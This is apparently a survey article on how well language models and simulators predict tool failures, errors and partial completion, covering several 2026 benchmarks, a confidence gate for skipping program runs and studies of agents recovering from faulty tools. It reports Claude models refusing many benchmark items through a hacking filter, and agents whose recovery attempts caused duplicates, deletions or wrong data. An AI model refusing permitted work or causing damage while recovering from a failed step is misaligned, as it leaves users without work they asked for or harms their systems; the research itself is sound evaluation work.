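GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%, and all models failed the same 631 items. Four Claude models refused many items, almost always because a filter against harmful hacking blocked the request. Saban and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because a simulator that returns nothing is useless to an agent. The last column excludes refused items from the total.

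| Model | Score | Items refused | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6% | 0 | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.1% | 0 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4% | 675 | 44.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.6% | 668 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.9% | 1,044 | 44.2% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 14.5% | 0 | 14.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.3% | 1,309 | 36.8% |
| Digital World Model | 5.2% | 0 | 5.2% |

The Claude models would score much higher without their refusals, but the last column isn't a fair comparison. Opus 5.5 refused more than half of the code items but only 16% of the games, so its score there covers a different mix of items from Astra's.

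Models also scored much lower when an action affected things not named in it, passing 5.1% of those items compared with 43.5% of items in which the action changed nothing. But nearly all the items with these wider effects are long audits, in which the model has to reconstruct a hidden state over hundreds of turns and report many values. Where Saban and colleagues measured an action's effects directly, scores didn't fall steadily as the effects spread.

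### Why models score better on errors

The final action returns an error or a block in 155 items and succeeds in the other 1,477. Together, the 20 models got 53.16% of the error items right but only 16.16% of the normal ones, and every model did better on the error items. This looks like the opposite of a happy-path bias. Saban and colleagues reject the explanation that the models simply predict errors too often, because the models predicted an error in only 1.21% of the cases where the action succeeds.

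The gap is weak evidence of bias in either direction, though, because in about 68% of failures on normal items the model correctly predicted that the action would succeed but got the resulting state wrong. Normal items offer many more chances for a mistake, since their typical correct response has 1,994 characters, compared with 464 for error items.

The error items are easier in other ways too. Only two of them change any state, and the event that decides the outcome is typically 31 turns back, compared with 309 for normal items. When Saban and colleagues compared error and normal items made by the same generating procedure, the gap shrank from 37 points to 4.57, though only 11 procedures produce both kinds. A regression that also controlled for the model and answer length put the gap at 7.43 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

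Testing for happy-path bias requires the two error rates instead. The models predicted success in 6.58% of the cases where the action fails. The total used for that percentage includes refusals, but the paper's other numbers can be used to exclude them. The counts below are rounded.

| | Action really fails | Action really succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers due (items × 20 models) | 3,100 | 29,540 |
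| Refused or empty | 299 | 3,487 |
| Wrong about whether the action succeeds | 204 false successes | 357 false errors |
| Share of usable answers | 7.3% | 1.4% |

So the models were about five times as likely to miss an error as to predict one that didn't occur. Taken at face value, these rates give a *d′* of about 3.7 and a *c* of about 0.38, almost the same bias toward predicting success as GPT-4 showed in Hora's test. The bias is no larger than the rarity of errors would justify, because fewer than one in ten items ends in an error, and at that base rate a *c* of about 0.6 would give the fewest mistakes. The pooled figures also combine 20 models that may be biased in different directions.

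The 7.3% could also be too low. Roughly 950 other usable answers to error items were wrong but did not clearly predict success. Some name the wrong error, and in others the predicted outcome may be unclear. If all of them implied success, the false-success rate would be 41%.

The false-success rate is much less uncertain for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra got 145 of the 155 error items right, so its rate is at most 6%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91 of the 94 it answered, and Fable 5.1 on 80 of 81.

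These are good results on a narrow kind of failure. A single procedure generated 89 of the 155 error items by replacing an existing object's name with a plausible name that doesn't exist, usually made from parts of real file names. A model can catch these errors by checking the name against the history, which requires care but no estimate of disk space, memory or running time.

Other errors depend on a limit set earlier. In one game, previous turns had used up a crafting quota, so the game refused the next attempt. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would work and reported "Crafted one charge for banana (2/2)". That answer is plausible from the final action alone, but the limit had appeared eleven turns earlier. Thirteen of the 20 models got this item right.

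### Errors hidden inside a successful response

The 1.4% figure for false errors may also be too low, because an action can succeed as a whole while parts of it fail. For instance, an audit of 24 requests returns normally even if its output lists some that must be denied. About 29% of the normal items have correct responses that seem to contain such denials or other error fields.

In one long audit, a request can go ahead only if the resource it concerns is "active". The environment computes the resource's status by adding a number called its "capability" to its version number and taking the remainder after dividing by four. A remainder of zero means "provisioned", one "active", two "suspended" and three "retired". The capability is set or changes 49 times over the history, and the environment never prints it.

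| | Capability | Version | Remainder of the sum after dividing by 4 | Status | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment and GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 60 | 1 | Active | Allowed |
| Grok 4.6 | 262 | 60 | 2 | Suspended | Denied |

Grok got the status right for the number it had, so its mistake was in tracking the capability. The denial then stopped the first batch of requests, and Grok's simulated system carried out none of the 12 requests that the real system completed. In 40 of the 76 audits of this type, Grok wrongly denied at least one request because of its status, and 17 of the 20 models did so at least once.

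An agent that relied on this simulator would learn that a legitimate request doesn't work. This is a false error in practice, but a count based on whether the whole audit returns normally would not include it. A model that loses track of the state can therefore predict either false errors or false successes, depending on how it gets the state wrong.

### Simulators that see the state and the code

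*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a software system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's feedback and a list of changes to the state. Because the models were given the current state, they didn't have to track it. They answered without extended reasoning. In the 400 samples, 20 tool calls fail with an error, 80 succeed without changing anything, and 300 succeed and change between one and twelve things.

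All seven models left the state unchanged in all 20 failures. This is weak evidence that they recognized the errors, because a model that never predicts a change would do equally well. Many of the models also predicted no change for actions that change five or more things.

The feedback is more informative, because a model that reproduces an error message exactly must have predicted the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 19 of the 20 failures, so it missed at most one. Five other models did it in 16 to 18, so each missed at most four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in only three, because it left out the status field that should accompany the message. With only 20 failures, even a model that predicted all of them could plausibly have a false-success rate of up to 14% on similar cases.

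According to Saban and colleagues, the analysis in EnvSimBench also includes the opposite mistake, in which a simulator invents a rule violation and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted. This mistake can't have been common for every model, at least on simple actions. Gemini's feedback was exactly right in 96% of the 50 samples with only one or two changes, so it could have blocked at most two valid actions there.

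The most serious weakness that Liu and colleagues found was in predicting changes to the state. On the 300 samples that change the state, no model predicted the full set of changes more than 23% of the time. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because some fields record when the tool runs.

Among samples with at least three changes, four of the models returned exactly the right feedback in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. An agent would read that its action had worked when the simulated system had made only some of the changes, or none. The simulator itself has then created a half-finished command, like a copy that returns zero with files missing.

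### Simulated terminals

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-AgentWorld on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals and software projects. In one published example, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts an out-of-memory error, with the full list of calls that led to it. The model can therefore simulate a crash in detail, but one example can't show how often it fails to predict one.

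The team's instructions for a simulated terminal include a case much like the backup on a full drive. The machine has 41 GB of free disk space in the starting description, but under a later instruction the model must behave as though only 2 GB were free. The model should let a large Python package finish downloading, then report that space ran out during unpacking, leave the downloaded file in the cache and show the temporary folder as full.

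The instruction specifies both the error and what remains afterwards, so the model doesn't have to predict this failure itself. Without the instruction, success would be the better prediction, given 41 GB of free space. Developers can use such instructions to train agents on failures that real environments rarely produce. But a simulator that follows them well may still fail to predict a full disk when no instruction mentions it.

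The team also built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from real interactions between frontier models and environments such as terminals. A language model compares each predicted response with the real one and rates its format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Saban and colleagues note that errors count only as part of these broad categories, while a separate automatic check confirms only that some sign of an error is present. If failures are rare in the interactions, a simulator could therefore miss many of them and still score well overall.

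The Qwen Team reports that its model beats existing frontier models on this benchmark, but the smaller of its two versions came 15th of 20 in GlobeBench. It did especially badly on items that test whether a model predicts failure exactly when the real system would fail, passing 11 of 112, while the median general-purpose model passed about 61. At least 98 of those items end in an error. On the ones it failed, the model predicted either success or the wrong error, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish the two. Training a model to imitate environments therefore didn't guarantee that it would predict errors well.

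Long and colleagues tried to improve simulated errors without further training. Their system, Trace2Env, turns old interaction records into a reference set of rules and examples. It compares recorded successes and failures of the same action to work out what the action requires. During a simulation it keeps a separate record of the current state, so a deleted file stays deleted. If that record doesn't mention a file, the system treats the file's existence as unknown instead of assuming it is missing, which should prevent some false errors.

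The system improved on ordinary prompting in all five ratings of single predictions. Long and colleagues also let an agent act inside two simulated text games, then replayed its actions in the real games. More of the actions remained valid than with ordinary prompting. The replay is a useful indirect check for false successes, because an action that only the simulator permits will fail in the real game. It is less likely to reveal false errors, because an agent blocked in the simulator may choose another action that works in both.

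### Predicting failures in real software projects

Models not trained as simulators also have some knowledge of how software behaves, which Bogomolov and Zharov call an implicit software world model. Their June 2026 study, mentioned in the previous section, showed the clearest bias toward predicting success among these tests. Eleven of the 12 models missed more than half of the failures.

The paper doesn't give the number of failing tests, but its published shares are all consistent with exactly 200. If the other 235 of its 435 examples passed, we can calculate the rates and the bias for each model.

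| Model | Failing tests missed, of 200 | Passing tests wrongly flagged, of 235 | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (26.5%) | 2 (1%) | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 101 (50.5%) | 29 (12%) | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 121 (60.5%) | 39 (17%) | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 131 (65.5%) | 15 (6%) | 1.0 |
| CWM | 158 (79%) | 24 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 195 (97.5%) | 1 (0.4%) | 2.3 |

All 12 models have a *c* of at least 0.6, although a value close to zero would suit a set with almost as many failures as successes. GPT-5.5 distinguishes failing tests from passing ones very well, with a *d′* of about 3.0, so it could have caught more failures with only a few extra false errors. The direction of the result doesn't depend on there being exactly 235 passing tests, because every *c* would be above zero even with 100.

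Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that the models rely on what the names and comments in the code imply instead of on its structure. They don't test this explanation, and there are others. Published projects normally pass their own tests, so a pass is a reasonable prediction for a model that isn't told how the researchers chose the examples. The bugs and their fixes are also public, so the models may have based their predictions on repaired code in their training data, which Hora's test didn't rule out either.

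These models missed far more failures than the models in GlobeBench did, where the pooled false-success rate may be as low as 7%. The difference is probably due largely to the kind of failure. A model can catch a made-up file name just by searching the history, but to catch a bug in a library it may have to follow a value through several functions. The two studies also tested mostly different models, so the comparison is rough.

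### After an operation fails halfway

Few tests cover what remains after an operation stops partway. EnvSimBench excludes such cases because it counts an action as a failure only if it returns an error and changes nothing. GlobeBench appears to be the only published benchmark that tests such cases directly, with 71 items on what Saban and colleagues call partial-failure semantics.

Each item involves a batch of operations that fails partway. The researchers varied the size of the batch, where and why it fails, and whether it is atomic. For example, if a batch of ten updates fails at the seventh, the database should show none of the updates if the batch is atomic and the first six if it isn't.

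GPT-6 Astra passed all 71 items, so the items contain enough information to work out the answer. The 18 general-purpose models passed a median of 14, Qwen-AgentWorld passed seven, the Digital World Model passed four, and the weakest model passed none. The pass rate across all 20 models was 25.35%.

That rate doesn't measure happy-path bias. For the non-atomic batch above, a model could predict that all ten updates went through, which would be a false success. It could predict that none did, on the wrong assumption that the database would undo them, or it could correctly list the first six but get one value wrong. All three answers fail the item, but only the first overestimates how much worked.

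Some wrong predictions are near misses. In an item about a partial database update, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the right products in the right format but gave one a stock of 5 instead of 6. In a related set of 51 audits, the environment reverses earlier steps with compensating actions. On one of these, GPT-5.5 gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also made the total off by one, but it got the other 88 fields right. Grok 4.6 passed 29 of these audits, and Astra passed all 51.

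Databases and business systems also tend to leave a tidier state after a failure than the interrupted `cp` in the backup example. No published benchmark appears to measure how well models predict which files are whole, cut short or missing after a full disk or a time limit stops a command. Saban and colleagues released every model's answers, so for the database items, at least, anyone could count how often a model predicted too many completed steps and how often too few without running new experiments.

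## Models trained on failed runs, and when to trust their predictions

If language models miss failures because people rarely publish failed runs, training on those runs should help. But if a model then mistakes fewer failures for successes, that wouldn't show whether it recognizes failures better or just predicts failure more often.

### A network that imitates an interpreter

Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs*, made an early attempt to train models to predict runtime errors. They took 2.44 million Python programs submitted to programming contests, ran each on one input with a one-second limit, and recorded what happened. Of these programs, 93.4% ran without an error, and the rest fell into 25 types of failure, including timeouts.

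To keep the network from always predicting "no error", the researchers sampled the training programs so that about half failed. The test set had the same balance.

Their network imitates an interpreter, the software that runs Python code line by line. An interpreter is at one line at a time, but the network spreads probability over all the lines. At each step, it moves the probability at a line to the lines that could run next. Some of it can go to an exception handler or, if there is none, to a special error point. After up to 174 steps, the network compares the probability at the error point with the probability at the normal exit:

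$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{error}} + p_{\text{exit}}}$$

The network can also be used to locate a failure, by adding up each line's contribution to the error point. The training data recorded whether and how each program failed but not on which line, yet the best version identified the right line for 68.8% of the failing programs.

That version predicted the exact outcome for 73.8% of the test programs, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Both networks received the same description of the program's input, and every network the researchers tested did worse without one. In one example, a program tries to read several lines of input when there is only one. Without the description, the network predicted "no error" with 71% confidence because it lacked information about the input. With the description, it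 gave the correct exception a 99% probability, although it attributed the error to the third line instead of the second.

A network trained on a balanced set, in which half the programs fail, will tend to overestimate the chance that an ordinary program fails. Suppose the network is well calibrated for the balanced set and gives a program an 80% chance of failing, or odds of 4 to 1. In the original collection, only 6.6% of programs fail, so the odds should be multiplied by 0.066/0.934, or about 0.07, which lowers the chance of failure to 22%. Without this correction, the network would predict many errors that don't occur.

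### Half a million logged runs

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on runs, most of which had failed, from agents that enter machine-learning competitions. These agents write a program, run it, read the output and revise the program. Each run may train a model for minutes or hours, so a good prediction of the output can save a lot of time.

Five agent models wrote programs for 17 past competitions. Of the 497,056 runs in the training data, 52.3% crashed, 7.0% timed out or were interrupted, and 40.7% ended without an exception. Predicting success is a sensible default for most commands that agents run, but not for these programs.

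MLE-World is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 fine-tuned on these runs. It reads the program, a list of installed packages, a summary of the data files and the time limit. It first predicts the exception class from 82 labels, one of which means "no exception". It then predicts the terminal output, the program's score on validation data, and whether the program wrote a submission file. The last prediction is useful because a program can finish normally without producing a submission, as at least 3,327 runs in the training data did.

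Ko and colleagues tested the model on 1,700 new programs, 100 from each competition. They gave the same prompt, without examples, to two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table shows how often each model named the right class.

| Real outcome | Programs | MLE-World | DeepSeek | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% | 43.2% |
| Crash | 1,094 | 83.7% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
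| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% | 24.7% |
| All | 1,700 | 86.4% | 57.2% | 27.5% |

Always guessing the most common class for the competition and the agent's stage of work would score 34.2%. Copying the result of the most similar training program would score 41.1%, so MLE-World does more than look up a similar run. MLE-World also predicted the terminal output correctly for 77.9% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek and 17.8% for Qwen3-Coder. A language model graded these predictions, mainly by whether the predicted error would lead an agent to the same fix as the real error. The grader agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases.

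MLE-World's accuracy on each type of crash didn't simply rise with the number of training examples. It identified all 161 syntax errors, though syntax errors made up only 8.2% of the crashes in training. It identified 78.3% of the `ValueError` crashes, the most common type in training at 28.0%, and half of the 26 crashes caused by an index out of range. Ko and colleagues explain that a syntax error is visible in the code, while predicting a timeout requires estimating the running time from the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of training rounds.

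### How often a crash passes for a clean run

Ko and colleagues don't report how often each model predicted a clean run for a program that crashed, so the false-success rates below are calculated from the accuracies. They are upper limits because, in some of the wrong answers about failing programs, the model may have predicted a crash but named the wrong exception.

| Model | False-error rate | False-success rate |
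|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 4.4% | at most 17.8% |
| DeepSeek | 20% to 40% | at most 43.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.8% | at most 79.5% |

DeepSeek's false-error rate is a range because 6.4% of its answers named no class.

The two prompted models wrongly predicted failure for many programs that ran normally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally assume code works. As in the tests by Spiess and colleagues, the prompt probably contributed, since it asks for the exception class first and instructs the models to predict the right exception when files are missing.

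MLE-World made 209 mistakes on failing programs. If more than about a quarter of them were predictions of a clean run, its false-success rate is higher than its false-error rate. The researchers checked the grading model on 120 cases, including 15 missed crashes and 10 falsely predicted crashes, but they chose those numbers to cover each kind of case, so the counts don't show how common each mistake is.

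### Did the failed runs make the difference?

Ko and colleagues kept the failed runs because they expect a model trained only on clean runs to be least accurate on buggy programs. This is plausible, since its training data would contain no crashes, but they didn't test it. Their comparison of MLE-World with the larger models can't show whether they are right, because MLE-World was also trained on many other programs for the same competitions, with the same data files.

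That familiarity seems to matter a great deal. On 300 programs from three competitions outside the training data, MLE-World named the right class for 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for DeepSeek and 30.3% for Qwen3-Coder, so its large lead over DeepSeek in naming exceptions disappeared. Some of what it learned did carry over to the new competitions, because its terminal output was still right more often than DeepSeek's (53.3% compared with 42.1%).

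According to *CWM*, the training data for Meta's Code World Model include traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace lists the lines in the order they ran, with the values of the variables, and uses a special marker for an exception. Meta also trained the model on 3 million records of agents working on software bugs, which it kept whether or not the agent succeeded.

To measure the effect of these traces, Meta trained smaller models with and without them. The traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%, so training on execution can greatly improve a model's predictions of what code will output. But those questions include no exceptions, so the result doesn't show that the traces improved predictions of exceptions. In Bogomolov and Zharov's study, Meta's full-sized model missed more of the failing tests than GPT-OSS-120B did.

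The traces gave no clear advantage in predicting whether a program ends, either. Meta tested the models on 230 programs, half of which can run forever. With written reasoning, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both got about 94% right. Without it, Code World Model scored 37%, less than the 50% it would have got by always answering that the program ends.

Long simulations are another problem. *Debugging code world models* tested the model on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because the model invented a line that wasn't next in the program. When the researcher supplied the correct line at each step, the model still tracked the values with 90% accuracy at 128 steps. After an invented line, the model is simulating a different program, so whether its simulation crashes is weak evidence of whether the real program will.

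### More failures, or a better eye for them

*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) shows how much worse a model trained on failures can perform outside its training data. Their system, FOCAL, reads a test and the code it tests, and predicts whether the test will pass. It learned from 1.77 million such pairs, 68.9% of which fail because the researchers inserted faults in the code. The training method also puts extra emphasis on failing cases.

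On new pairs made in the same way, FOCAL was right 97.65% of the time and missed 4.3% of the failures. The researchers then tested FOCAL and an older system, SEER, on 25 unfamiliar projects in which 9.1% of the pairs fail. The false errors, FOCAL's accuracy and the last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Failures caught, of about 20,800 | Passing pairs flagged, of about 208,600 | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
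|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER | 614 (3%) | 10,300 (5%) | 86.7% | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| FOCAL | 4,856 (23%) | 25,300 (12%) | 82.0% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Always predicting a pass | 0 | 0 | 90.9% | | |

FOCAL predicts failure more readily than SEER and is somewhat better at telling failures from passes. SEER flagged a smaller share of the failing pairs than of the passing ones, so lowering its threshold alone wouldn't have helped. Still, FOCAL's *d′*, a measure of how well it separates failures from passes, fell from about 4.3 on familiar data to 0.4 on unfamiliar data, and Zhao and colleagues say FOCAL misses too many failures to be dependable.

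The new projects were unfamiliar, and their failures also had a different source. The failures in training came from faults inserted in the code being tested, while those in the new projects came from removing the part of a test that handles an expected exception. FOCAL may have become very good at recognizing inserted faults without learning much about other failures. Its design also differs from SEER's, so its advantage can't be attributed to the share of failures in training.

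The evidence suggests that training on logged runs can make a model much better at predicting failures like the ones it has seen. But none of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different shares of failed runs, so we don't yet know how much of the improvement comes from the failed runs themselves. We also don't know how much of it would carry over to other kinds of failure.

### MLE-World's confidence gate

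A model that misses some failures can still be useful if its confidence shows which predictions to check. In Ko and colleagues' system, an agent generally writes four candidate programs at each step and uses MLE-World's predictions to choose or combine them. A "gate" then determines whether the system runs the resulting program or relies on its predicted output.

The gate uses the probabilities that MLE-World gives to the exception classes. If *x* is the program with its other inputs and *k* is a class, the confidence score is the probability of the likeliest class:

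$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_k\, p(k \mid x)$$

The system runs the program if

$$p_{\max}(x) < \gamma$$

where the threshold γ is γ<sub>s</sub> for a predicted success and γ<sub>f</sub> for a predicted failure. Two rules override the gate. The system always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, and it never runs one that it expects to time out. Timeouts made up less than 3% of the agent's runs without MLE-World but took half of the running time. The second rule means that nobody discovers when a predicted timeout was a false error.

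Ko and colleagues set γ<sub>s</sub> to 0.50 and γ<sub>f</sub> to either 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent chooses among its candidates. The table applies 0.50 and 0.83 to three imaginary programs, none of which would be a new best.

| Program | No exception | `ValueError` | All other exceptions | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 25% | 13% | Success | Rely on the prediction |
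| B | 25% | 62% | 13% | `ValueError` | Run |
| C | 40% | 35% | 25% | Success | Run |

The model predicts success for Program C even though it assigns a 60% probability to failure. Failure is divided among 81 labels and success has only one, so "no exception" can be the most likely label even when failure is more likely overall. Even a perfectly calibrated model could produce false successes this way. The threshold of 0.50 catches these cases because the system relies on a predicted success only when its probability is at least 0.50.

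Programs A and B have the same confidence score, but the gate runs only B because programs that MLE-World predicts will fail take much less time to run. They typically stop after 3 seconds and give the agent an exact error message, while predicted successes typically run for 115 seconds. On the 1,700 test programs, a success threshold of 0.50 would skip 99.6% of the running time of the predicted successes that the researchers examined, but the predicted score was more than 5% off in 17.8% of the skipped cases. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would lower that share only to 15.5%, and would reduce the running time skipped to 67.7%.

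The gate reduced real running time by 30% to 40% with no clear loss in the agent's competition results. In a separate comparison, it used 19% less running time than a gate that chose at random which programs to run, with about the same results.

MLE-World's predictions also help the agent avoid failures. At 153 points from recorded agent runs, the researchers executed all four candidates to see which would have worked. A random choice gave a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Choosing with MLE-World's predictions raised this to 41.9%, although at 80 of the 153 points the model predicted that none of the four would produce a usable result.

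### Why a gate that saves time may not prevent damage

A crash in these competitions wastes some computing time, and the agent can try again. A wrong prediction of success can do far more harm elsewhere. Suppose a gate with the same thresholds controlled whether `rm` deletes the original in the backup example. If the model gave the copy a 62% chance of success, the same as for program A, `rm` would run without a check. Under the earlier rule, comparing the folders is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad copy exceeds about 0.1%, so the success threshold would have to be about 0.999 instead of 0.50.

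The published results can't show whether 99.9% confidence means one failure in a thousand. Ko and colleagues divided the 1,700 test programs into five groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose from each group to the next, so the score is useful for ranking predictions. But each group has only 340 programs. Even if the model correctly predicted success for all 340, a failure rate of up to about 0.9% would still be plausible. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct predictions of success in a row.

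With γ<sub>f</sub> at 0.83, the gate requires more confidence to accept a predicted failure than a predicted success. This makes sense when failed runs are short. Before a deletion, however, wrongly predicting success is the worse mistake, so the stricter threshold should apply to predicted successes.

When confidence is low, the gate runs the program. That is safe for a competition entry in an isolated environment, but running `rm` to check whether it is safe could delete the files the check was meant to protect. A gate meant to prevent damage would have to do something reversible instead, such as comparing the folders, making another copy or asking the user.

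The training data also leave out some of the failures that matter most here. Ko and colleagues removed runs whose outcome depended on the surrounding system instead of the program, such as those that failed because of a network fault or the host machine's memory limits. This is reasonable for learning what a program does, but it makes MLE-World's accuracy weak evidence of how well it would predict failures such as a lost connection during a copy. MLE-World also doesn't explicitly predict which files a failed run leaves behind, apart from the submission file, so even if it correctly predicted a crash, an agent wouldn't know what to clean up.

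## Agents at work when a step fails or stops halfway

An agent that runs a command can read the result instead of predicting it, but it still has to notice failures and repair whatever the command left half done. To study how well agents do this, researchers have deliberately broken the agents' tools and read logs of failed runs. Users have also reported accidents. Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on happy-path bias, because an agent can overlook a failure without having predicted success.

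### A calculator that gives wrong answers

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems and a broken calculator's output. They generated 300 problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and corrupted the correct answers by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. An answer of 25 could become 21, 205 or −25, with no error message.

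The models often copied the tool's wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than when they solved the problems unaided. When the models reasoned in writing, a simple warning that the tool can be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Part of this gain came from the models rejecting more outputs in general, including correct ones. In a second test, they had to accept or reject 300 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones. Without a warning, the smaller models mostly erred by accepting wrong outputs. With a warning or similar hints, they rejected many correct ones. The warning raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 79% to 86% when it answered directly, but lowered it from 70% to 67% when it reasoned in writing, so it did not reliably help the model tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

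Another part of the study tests something close to execution prediction. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw a simulated household robot's camera image and its next planned action, and had to reject actions that would fail, such as moving forward into an obstacle. Their best F1 scores were 60% and 65%, respectively. A checklist of ways an action can fail raised Gemini's score from 49% to 63% when it answered directly, much as mentioning exceptions helped the models that Spiess and colleagues tested. Again, F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common.

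### Failures with and without an error message

Agents usually have to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task, rather than judge one result at a time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with six models and 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages, but a corrupted result gave the agent a plausible wrong value without any error message, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

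A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state with the state the same model reached in a separate run without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
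|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents reported nearly all the explicit errors but missed about 41% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in more than a quarter of cases where the call had worked. Taking these false alarms into account, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values. An agent that assumed every step works would raise hardly any false alarms, so these results suggest trouble telling good values from bad ones more than a general expectation of success. The grading is noisy, though. The language model grader agreed with a human on 86% of 92 cases, and an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

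The high recovery rate after a wrong value can include runs where the agent gave the user a wrong answer. If an agent reads the wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the system can still end in the correct state. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar problem with faults modeled on real production incidents. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the task's test.

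Kraishan also found that noticing more faults did not necessarily mean recovering from more of them. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. Across all faulty runs, agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they noticed the problem and 55.7% when they didn't, but that comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among faults of the same kind, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

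Kraishan found that a prompt instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected did not help two Claude models detect wrong values. They detected 59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Sun and colleagues got a different result with their warning, perhaps because their models had only one output to judge, while Kraishan's also had a plan to carry out. Training may help more than a prompt. According to Kraishan, an earlier project called PALADIN trained agents on runs with injected errors and raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%.

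Separate software can check the results instead, but it also tends to miss errors in plausible text. The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 where the corruption was inside plausible text. The monitor didn't raise the share of tasks that the agents completed.

### After a timeout, did the step happen?

The faults in Kraishan's study never left the environment half changed, which makes them easier to handle than many real ones. For example, a payment request that times out may or may not have gone through. The agent can stop, send the request again as a new payment, or resend it with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

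| Agent's next action | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send a new payment | Customer pays twice | Correct |
| Resend with the same key | Correct | Correct |
| Stop | Correct | Payment is missing |

Let *q* be the chance that the payment went through, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *M* the cost of a missing payment. Without a key, sending a new payment costs *qD* on average, and stopping costs (1 − *q*)*M*. Sending it again is therefore better only when

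$$q < \frac{M}{M + D}$$

If a duplicate payment is ten times as bad as a missing one, *q* has to be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Here, expecting failure too readily does more harm than expecting success too readily, which is the reverse of the backup example.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested such decisions on four invented software-engineering tasks. It replayed each decision in every hidden situation that fitted what the agent had seen, so an agent could not score well by guessing which one it was in. In one experiment, the agent had a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". With other phrasings of the same kind, the totals were 113 and 27 out of 120. The rules for using the keys were the same throughout, so Luna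 was choosing largely by the label, much as the comment "correct code" swayed the code judges. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time.

In a second experiment, the instructions did not make clear what a lookup could show about the earlier request. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. An agent's retry rate is therefore poor evidence of the probability it assigns to the first attempt having worked.

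Partial completion adds another problem, because the step has neither fully succeeded nor fully failed. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines recorded runs in which the state of the system confirmed that a step had only partly taken effect. In about one in four of these cases, the agent's attempt to continue left something that violated the task. The harm included duplicates, but a third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong data that the agent wrote for the first time.

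### What models expected before terminal tasks

The experiments above start after a tool has returned something. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a study of terminal agents, also recorded what models expected before they started a task. It compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model estimated its chance of success on each task from the description alone, then made up to 32 separate attempts at it.

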